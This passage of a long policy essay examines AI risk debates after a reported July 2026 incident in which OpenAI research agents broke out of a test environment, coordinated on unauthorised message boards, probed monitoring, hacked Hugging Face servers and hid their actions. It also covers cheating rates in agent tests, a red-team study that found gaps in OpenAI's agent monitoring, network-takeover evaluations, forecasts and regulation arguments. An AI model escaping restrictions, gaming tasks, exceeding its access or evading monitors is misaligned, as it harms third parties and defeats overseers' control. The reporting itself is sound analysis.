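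Some members also objected to how others talk about the danger. At the launch, a reporter asked about recent warnings, particularly former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's. He had claimed that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member from Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

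In its coverage of the event, China's Global Times wrongly reported in a headline that UN experts had refuted the AI "doomsday theory" (陈, 2026, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*). Barral and Ressa had criticised a style of warning, and their panel issued its own warning the same day.

The panel's independence is open to question. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it was assessing. This matters more for its judgement about the future than for its account of what happened in July, which anyone can compare with what Hugging Face and OpenAI published.

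Other critics accept the facts but reject the panel's interpretation. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so they took harmful shortcuts. Tucker and colleagues also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of intentions. In their view, that reasoning is only text that is plausible given the training data and the prompt.

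OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company ran impossible tasks with reduced safeguards and missed signs of trouble for weeks. But it also found that unauthorised messaging and probing of its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. That suggests the training was making the behaviour more frequent, and that poor security on the test was not the only problem. The agents did break into the servers, whether or not "cheat" is the right word for what a machine without a mind does.

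The panel and these critics agree that something happened but disagree about who is to blame and what would help. Tucker and colleagues want the law to hold companies liable for what their systems do, and Nguyen and colleagues worry that talk of "rogue" agents will give OpenAI a ready-made defence.

### What the tests show

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, judged that some of the abilities an AI system would need to evade human control were improving. The House of Lords Library said it was not known how quickly those abilities might advance or whether AI systems would use them. Three sets of results from late 2026 partly answer these questions, and each concerns one of Bengio's three conditions.

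In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute tested whether AI models could take over a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack and left without a deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. So within months of the July attack, OpenAI had models that were clearly better at breaking into networks than one of the models involved in it.

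The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Real companies often have people and software looking for intruders, as Hugging Face did. The result shows what these models can do against an undefended network when someone tells them to attack it, but it is little evidence of whether they would attack one unprompted.

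Evidence on unintended goals comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Sceptics can take some comfort from this, because the model that cheated least is also one of the two that took over the institute's network. Greater ability does not have to bring worse behaviour, and developers seem to have considerable influence over how much their models cheat. But a low rate can still produce many incidents. If a company ran 10,000 agents that each cheated 0.8% of the time, about 80 would cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July, and a single agent started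 the main message board that the others joined.

Cheating on a task is also very different from trying to escape human control. The rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. This is a practical worry because agents in the July incident spent much of their effort reasoning about how the exam would score them.

The remaining condition is an environment that lets an agent act. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week search for gaps in the system OpenAI was using to monitor its own agents as of 21 July. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial, error and reward. The first message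 boards had appeared during such runs. The researchers had deep access, which would have made gaps easier to find, and finding a gap does not prove that any agent had used it. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these three tests put a capable model, an unintended goal and a weak environment together. The Hugging Face incident did, by accident.

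### Forecasts of catastrophe

No incident or test so far gives a probability of human extinction, so researchers have asked people to estimate one. The largest such survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to about 16%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

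Only about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. A separate group of respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The narrower outcome is one way the broader one could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Many respondents were probably giving a rough impression rather than a considered judgement.

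The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers with a 2022 tournament in which participants exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to be persuasive. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), compares AI experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The debate hardly brought the two groups' forecasts closer together.

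Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more, which weakens the case for preferring their lower numbers because of their records. They expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. It happened in 2025. This doesn't prove the experts right about extinction, however. The institute found no clear link between how well individuals had predicted the short term and how worried they were about the long term.

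Both sets of forecasts also predate the Hugging Face incident. Such an attack would not be very surprising even if AI were never going to cause a catastrophe, because careless security around capable hacking programs could produce one. So the incident is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk somewhat, but not to jump from 1% to 50%. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes it more seriously. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and added that it might be the last one people get.

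At the other extreme, Jensen Huang put the chance that 2030 would bring the end of the world at 0% in the CBS interview that 陈 cites. A tiny probability by 2030 is easy to defend, since few years remain and nobody has described in detail how AI would kill everyone so soon. But under Bayes' rule, a probability that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, so no incident or test could change Huang's mind.

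Amodei's fear of a botnet across the whole internet is more useful as a forecast, because people can soon check it. The period he gave ends between March and September 2027. If models still lack the ability to create such a botnet by then, his judgement about timing will deserve less trust. The absence of an attack would be weaker evidence against him, since better safeguards could also explain it.

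### The sceptics' best case

The best argument against the warnings of extinction is that the events of July, though real, were far from the end of humanity. The agents' goal, so far as they had one, was to pass an exam. They depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and OpenAI could turn those off. To kill everyone, AI systems would need a goal that led them to do it, a way to keep running after people tried to stop them, and some means of killing billions of people who were fighting back. Nobody has observed an AI system with all of these. Each further step may be possible, but extinction would require all of them, and evidence for the first is only weak evidence for the last.

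Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in what AI can do from its spread through the economy, which they think will take decades, partly because of how earlier technologies spread. They argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power over anything important. Someone has to connect it to the power grid or put it in charge of money, and organisations will do that only after it has proved reliable where less is at stake. They expect that an AI that pursued its goals in wild and destructive ways would fail at less important tasks long before anyone trusted it with these.

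They also doubt that developers can make a model safe just by adjusting it, because safety depends on how people use it. A salesman and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, and often nothing in the request distinguishes them. Protection therefore has to come from outside the model, through familiar methods such as access limits, monitoring, and automatic shut-offs. These methods don't need to be perfect if several are used together, because one can catch what another misses.

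Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so their percentages are mostly personal impressions. The inconsistent medians in Grace's survey fit this view. However, the criticism applies equally to low estimates, such as a superforecaster's 0.38%, and to high ones, such as 50%.

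The Hugging Face incident supports part of their case. The safeguards that failed were ordinary, such as keeping programs isolated and reading the alerts. Ordinary safeguards also helped end the attack, which Hugging Face first detected with software that looks for unusual activity. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to run a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead.

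But the incident also exposes a gap in the argument that slow adoption protects people from systems that organisations have not yet chosen to trust. Nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to trust OpenAI's research model, which was still inside OpenAI's test environment, yet agents running on it took access that nobody had given them. An agent that can break into a network does not have to wait for the network's owner to adopt AI. So where AI can hack, how fast it is adopted matters less, and much depends on whether defenders improve as fast as attackers. The UN panel thinks safeguards are currently falling behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders too, as it helped Hugging Face, and the evidence so far does not settle who is right.

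Events so far refute the claim that the warnings have no basis. AI agents have escaped their developer's restrictions, attacked another company and tried to hide what they were doing, and newer models are better at breaking into networks. No one knows how likely this is to end in catastrophe, and careful people's estimates range from well under 1% to more than 10%. It is reasonable to think the true figure is very low, but the best argument for that view is that ordinary safeguards will contain a real danger, which does not support the claim that the danger was made up.

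## The growth-first argument against precautionary regulation

A government can accept that AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked another company, and still refuse to slow the technology down. The growth-first argument offers it a reason. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI will bring very large economic gains.
2. Precautionary rules would delay or shrink those gains.
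3. The cost of the delay is greater than the harm the rules would prevent.
4. Rival countries, above all China, will not wait.
5. Governments can deal with harms as they appear, using existing law.

The argument needs the first three claims. The claim about China makes delay look more harmful, and the claim about existing law makes precaution look less useful. Losing either would weaken the argument but not defeat it.

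### How US officials make the case

Vice President JD Vance made the growth-first argument on 11 February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He compared AI with the steam engine and with Bessemer steel, the first steel that manufacturers could make cheaply in bulk. He warned that this new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks.

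Vance took his examples of bad regulation from the European Union. He criticised the Digital Services Act for its rules on taking down content and policing misinformation. He said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, made small firms choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. He gave no figures. He also repeated the regulatory capture argument, that rules favour the companies already on top. Near the end he said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". So he was arguing about priorities, and he did not deny that AI could be dangerous.

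Five months later the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) turned the speech into policy. It says the United States must win a race for global dominance, as it won the space race, and calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Yet the plan also takes some dangers seriously. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that the most powerful models may soon pose new risks of cyberattacks and of biological and nuclear weapons. It tells a government testing centre to evaluate frontier models for those risks. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan, was suggesting a year later that the alarm about AI was a psychological operation.

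Another signatory, Michael Kratsios, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and has made the argument abroad. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) said that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a historical warning, describing it as a foundation for abundance that the world abandoned.

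At the start of September, Kratsios was pressing the G20 countries for lighter regulation, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Later that month, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, he told the UN Security Council that nothing justified pausing the technology or putting it under new global structures, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had expressed the same general attitude more positively in June, when he said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

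The officials talk at length about how large the gains will be but say very little about how to weigh them against a possible disaster. Vance came closest when he said that holding back would change the future of the project America's founders began, but he did not compare that loss with any particular harm. Premises 1 and 3 need separate treatment, because the size of the gains is a question for growth economics, and counting compliance costs cannot settle how much growth would justify a small chance of catastrophe. The other three premises can be tested more directly.

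### What regulation has cost

The GDPR provides the best evidence because it took effect across the EU in May 2018, so economists could compare what happened before and after. Their findings lend some support to Vance's position, though he did not cite them.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the missing launches were probably the bigger loss. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches loses some successful apps along with the failures. The researchers estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to users by about a third.

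Demirer and colleagues (2024) looked at businesses more broadly, using records from a cloud computing provider. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The European firms behaved as though the law had made data about 20% more expensive.

Vance's point about incumbents also has some support. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that in the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

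These studies show that a broad law can reduce innovation, which is all that premise 2 requires. They cannot show that the GDPR was a mistake, because they measure its costs but not the value of the privacy Europeans gained.

In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis blames European digital rules since the 1990s for slow growth in France and Germany. He writes that their economies grew only a fourth as fast as those of America and China. He cites no study, and the comparison cannot be right for both America and China, because China's economy grew roughly three times as fast as America's over that period. France and Germany grew at around half the American rate.

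That gap has other explanations. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lacks technology giants mainly because its market is fragmented, its investors are cautious, its bankruptcy laws are harsh and it attracts too few skilled immigrants. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already enormous before the GDPR existed. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, blamed several of the same things in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, but he also listed digital regulation among the burdens on young companies. On this evidence, regulation seems to be one cause among several.

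Estimates for American state laws on AI are weaker, because most are projections and many come from groups with a stake in the answer. One of the better ones is a 2024 assessment by California's privacy agency of its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. It put the first-year cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of one per cent of the state's annual output. The agency later narrowed the rules, and the estimate fell by more than half. A far larger estimate, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, concerns privacy laws rather than AI laws. The foundation warned in 2022 that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, assuming that all 50 states passed their own.

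Advocates of frontier rules reply that these arguments have little to do with the rules they want. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, from airlines to dentists. California's 2025 law on frontier models imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties don't fall on the start-ups and graduate students that Vance promised to protect.

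The direct cost to those few developers is small. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If outside evaluators, extra security and lawyers cost each of the four $250 million a year, the total would be $1 billion, or about 0.14% of that spending. The industry also has not suffered much so far, since the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is close to the $700 billion or so that Vance, speaking in Paris, had expected the whole world to spend in 2028.

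Delay does more harm than paperwork. If a rule held back every new frontier model for three months, thousands of businesses that build products on those models would also wait three months, even though the rule did not apply to them directly. Premise 2 is therefore nearly false for a law that makes developers publish their safety plans, but true for Amodei's proposal, which is designed to limit the pace of progress. Anyone who wants the slower pace has to argue that its benefits outweigh the harm from delay.

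Some rules may speed up the adoption of AI. The White House plan blames slow adoption partly on complex regulation, but also on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Kratsios named trust as one of two main limits on adoption in the United States, and said that frameworks to protect the public are necessary to earn it. He meant rules for particular uses of AI and protections for children, workers and copyright, not rules for frontier models. But his example of nuclear power suggests that the argument also applies to frontier models. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and public support fell. The industry already had serious trouble with costs, so the accident was not the only cause of its decline, but a government that wants AI to avoid a similar decline has a reason to prevent serious accidents.

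### Permissionless innovation and the risks of precaution

Much of the theory behind the growth-first argument comes from Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must first make a compelling case that the technology will cause serious harm. He thinks society can fix most problems as they arise, and that people learn what is dangerous and what is useful mainly by trying things. He also argues that a government that plans around the worst case will prevent the best outcomes.

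His favourite example is the commercial internet. In the 1990s the United States let people start websites without a licence and shielded those sites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and American companies went on to dominate the industry. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, praised the Paris speech as a statement of the same philosophy.

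The internet is a good precedent for most uses of AI. If a company's chatbot is clumsy, customers go elsewhere and rivals learn from the mistake. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can trace them to a cause. Thierer accepts this, and allows for some precaution where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Loss of control over a very capable AI system would certainly be catastrophic, and perhaps irreversible. People now disagree about whether it is tangible and immediate, and the events of July 2026 made it more tangible than it was when Thierer wrote.

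Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, objects to precaution for a different reason. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle defeats itself. It requires governments to act against any possible harm, even without proof. But regulation can also cause harm, so the principle also forbids regulating, and a government that followed it consistently could do nothing.

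Germany's nuclear phase-out illustrates his point. The government began closing reactors in 2011 to protect people from an accident like the one at Fukushima in Japan. Power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning coal. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A rule that delayed an AI system capable of finding new medicines could also cause deaths, and nobody could identify the victims.

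This is a good objection to a rule that nobody may release an AI model until its safety is certain, but a poor one to precaution in general, and Sunstein did not use it that way. In the same book he defended what he called an anti-catastrophe principle, which says that when the worst outcome would be a catastrophe and nobody can say how likely it is, governments should take precautions against it while paying attention to what they cost. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in September 2026 that there is no reliable estimate of the chance of human extinction, which is close to the situation Sunstein described. He would still want to know what a particular rule would cost and whether a cheaper one would be enough.

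### The race with China

Trump gave reporters his version of premise 4, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). This counts against regulation only if the United States has a lead that rules would shrink, and if losing that lead would be worse than the danger of developing AI quickly.

ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States leads China "by a lot". Independent estimates suggest a smaller lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Sacks himself had said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. These comparisons rely on models that the public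 can use, but American companies also keep stronger models to themselves, as OpenAI was doing in July, so the real lead could be longer.

A short lead makes the race argument sound more urgent, but how quickly rules would shrink the lead depends on how much they slow American progress and for how long. Suppose the lead is seven months and China keeps its present speed. A single two-month delay would cut the lead to five months. A rule that permanently slowed American progress by 10% would shrink the lead by a tenth of a month every month, and China would need nearly six years to catch up. With a 25% slowdown, it would need a little over two years.

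China might also slow down if America did, because followers save time by copying. Kratsios boasted that when competitor nations announce breakthroughs, American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". If he is right, China would have less to copy if America slowed down, and the American lead would shrink more slowly than in the sums above.

Chips probably matter more to the American lead over China than safety rules do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, against 15% for China. Having an outside evaluator at Anthropic wouldn't narrow that gap, but selling advanced chips to China would, which is why the White House plan called for tighter export controls. The administration has since let some sales resume.

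Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their chatbots before offering them to the public. The rules mostly concern political content and are a bad model for a free country, but they are still a check before release, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite them.

### What Xi Jinping has said, and what a race justifies

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has not said that China will slow its AI development. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, but he also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI safe and under control. That November he proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold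 writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi's position.

It is hard to judge how much this is worth. Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* reports that China joined more than 60 countries at the summit in signing a declaration on responsible AI, which the United States did not sign. But the declaration was not binding, and China did not join the call for binding measures in September 2026. The White House suspects that China uses international bodies to shape standards in its own favour. Xi did agree with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the promise required neither side to give anything up, and neither can verify that the other is keeping it. Roytburg reported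 that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI when they met in September 2026, so Trump's rejection of global control did not rule out talking to China.

Sam Altman told the Security Council that beating other companies "is not a reason to make rash decisions", and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, according to ABC News. This is a better argument against rushing to beat other companies than against rushing to beat other countries, since Altman would presumably mind losing to Anthropic less than Trump would mind losing to China. ABC News also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models since calling for a slower pace.

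A simple calculation shows when a race between countries does justify speed. Suppose that an American win without loss of control is worth 100 to Americans, that loss of control is worth nothing to anybody, and that a Chinese win without loss of control is worth something in between. The numbers are invented:

- If both countries race, the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and the winner has a 10% chance of losing control.
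- If the United States alone takes care, its chance of winning falls to 70%. Its risk of losing control falls to 4%, while China's stays at 10%.
- If both take care, the United States again has a 90% chance of winning, and the winner's risk is 4%.

| | Value to Americans if a Chinese win is worth 50 | Value to Americans if a Chinese win is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Only the United States takes care | 80.7 | 91.5 |
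| Both take care | 91.2 | 95.0 |

With these numbers, slowing down unilaterally is a mistake for anyone who thinks a Chinese win would be very bad, which here means a value above about 77. But both countries taking care is better than both racing, however bad a Chinese win would be, because the danger is the same whoever builds the system. The calculation leaves out the losses from delay, which belong to premise 3.

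*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of competing AI teams. In this model, the more each team dislikes the prospect of a rival winning, the more risk it will accept to get there first. Teams may also take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, so openness alone may not make the race safer.

The race argument is therefore a fair reason not to slow down alone, but it gives little reason to refuse an agreement. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, since a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one that is not. Trump could reasonably doubt that verification is possible, but he has mostly argued about winning the race instead.

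Other, smaller steps would slow AI development very little. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the leading countries to share information about emerging safety risks. A warning about how one company's agents escaped could help a rival avoid the same accident without revealing how to build a better model.

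### Whether governments can wait for the harm

Xinhua reported that Trump told the United Nations his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Kratsios prefers to update existing rules for each sector, so that medical regulators deal with medical AI and financial regulators with financial AI. Sacks relies on the courts. Garekar quotes him telling the AI companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a seriously damaging cyberattack. On this view, fear of lawsuits should make the companies careful without a new regulator.

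This can work well when the harm is reversible. American law has banned racial discrimination in lending since the 1970s, whatever tool the lender uses. If a bank's AI model sets higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same finances, a regulator can compare the loans, order refunds and make the bank fix the model. Nobody has to license the model beforehand, and waiting lets the authorities respond to an actual problem.

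This depends on the regulator noticing the pattern, identifying the bank and having the will to act. A government that wants to rely on punishment after the fact has less reason than most to make punishment harder. Yet the White House plan ordered a review of investigations opened under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The review was meant to make sure that none of them relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

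If an AI model helped someone make a virus that killed a million people, prosecutors could jail the culprit and the families could sue the developer, but neither would bring anyone back. The threat of a lawsuit would also have been too weak a deterrent. Suppose such a disaster had a 1% chance of happening and would do $1 trillion of damage, and the developer was worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that much to prevent it. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and a company that cared only about money would spend no more than that. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), arguing that safety rules work better than lawsuits when the firm responsible could not pay for the damage or would probably escape being sued.

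The White House seems to agree on biology. Its plan includes precautionary regulation that would apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Federally funded laboratories could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers' identities, and the plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

The administration has taken precautions with frontier models too. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export control law because the country had no safety law written for AI. Existing law let the government impose the ban, but export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they give developers little idea of what they must do to make a model safe enough to sell. Kratsios told the summit in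 New Delhi that businesses need certainty about the rules, and a ban without a published standard gives them very little.

The attack on Hugging Face falls between the bank and the virus. The damage was small and repairable, and several authorities are now investigating, much as premise 5 would predict. But waiting for harm works only if someone notices the harm while it is still small, and OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

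## What the comparison with the Industrial Revolution claims

The growth-first argument starts from the premise that AI will bring very large economic gains, and its defenders usually convey their size by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. That comparison can carry five separate claims:

1. Size: AI will add at least as much to the economy as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Speed: a change on that scale will take years or decades instead of a century or more.
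3. National rank: countries that adopt AI early will pull ahead of the others for generations.
4. Inevitability: AI will spread whatever anyone does, so resistance is futile.
5. Policy: governments should therefore not regulate it.

Someone with good evidence for one of these claims may have none for another. Trump combined the claims about size and policy at the United Nations, when he said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

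### How officials use it

Vance's version of the size claim is fairly modest. In the Paris speech that Roll Call transcribed, he put AI "on par with the invention of the steam engine or Bessemer steel". These were single inventions, and 87 years separate James Watt's steam engine patent from Henry Bessemer's steel patent. Matching either would be a great achievement, but much less than matching the whole Industrial Revolution.

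His warning that overregulation could prevent the new revolution is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is inevitable, since Europe's regulators could not stop something inevitable. Officials can resolve the conflict by saying that AI will certainly arrive somewhere but that any one country could miss it.

The White House makes roughly this argument in the introduction to its AI Action Plan, where it calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and promises an "industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." The industrial part consists of new materials, chemicals, drugs and ways to harness energy. The introduction describes the kind of change officials hope for but gives no figure for it.

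The day after Trump's "hoax" posts, Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (2026) reported that he expected AI to be bigger than the internet. A week later he was comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, which is a far larger claim.

### The Council of Economic Advisers' report

The fullest official version of the comparison is *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House body that advises the president on economics. The paper's title borrows a term, popularised by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world.

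The council reasons that most economies once grew at a similarly slow rate, that industrialization then made some grow faster than others, and that AI might do the same. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third. It concludes that Trump's policy of deregulation and rapid building is laying the groundwork for American dominance.

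The council poses the second divergence as a question, and its figures suggest why. The estimates it collected of how much AI will raise GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. For comparison, it cites an estimate that information technology raised American GDP by about 14%. Of the eight estimates for AI, five are wholly below 14%, two are ranges that include it, and one is above it. The comparison is rough, because computers had decades to produce their effect. Still, most of the estimates suggest an effect closer to that of computers than to that of the Industrial Revolution.

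These estimates also concern the level of GDP, whereas the Industrial Revolution raised the rate of growth and kept it higher. If AI makes an economy 7% bigger and growth then returns to its old rate, the economy will still be 7% bigger after fifty years than it would have been otherwise. If AI instead permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 3%, the economy will be 10% bigger after ten years and 63% bigger after fifty.

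The report does mention one case that would dwarf the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every task people do, the economy could grow by 45% a year, doubling in less than two years. But the council's analysis mostly excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, even though the council notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter in the president's annual economic report, repeated both the argument and the exclusion in April. The official analysis therefore mostly leaves out the technology that could bring explosive growth and that worries people most.

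Hanson's case is also hard to reconcile with what officials promise workers. Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings", and the Action Plan makes a similar promise. But growth of 45% a year depends on machines replacing people completely, so an official who rules out replacement also rules out the largest gains. The council says that its other estimates assume only partial replacement.

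The council's evidence on speed is mixed. The computing power used to train a model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the leading AI companies' revenues were tripling annually. But these figures measure what companies put into AI and earn from it. The council accepts that gains in the wider economy come later, because businesses have to reorganise first. It notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments in the 1970s and 1980s.

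The council infers too much from AI-related investment, which raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It likens this to the railway boom, when American railway investment rose from 0.2% of GDP in 1830 to 2.6% in 1854, and writes that the AI investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect. But a construction boom cannot refute those estimates, because they concern lasting gains, and building a data centre adds to GDP during construction whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

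The case that national rank in AI matters is also weaker than country rankings suggest. The United States had $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion for China. Yet the council also cites a Microsoft report that found the best Israeli model was only 11 months behind the best American one, even though Israel came last of the seven countries near the frontier. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's AI use in 2024. A firm in Brazil can rent an American model soon after its release, which no eighteenth-century firm could do with a British cotton mill. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of use, partly because they lack electricity. The poorest countries therefore look more likely to diverge from everyone else than America and Europe do from each other.

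The council also cites Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its members' economies grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and autumn 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 countries. The council finds this unsurprising in a group with a "forward-looking view of AI and technology". But the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, after this growth. The members also include Gulf states whose economies depend largely on oil and gas.

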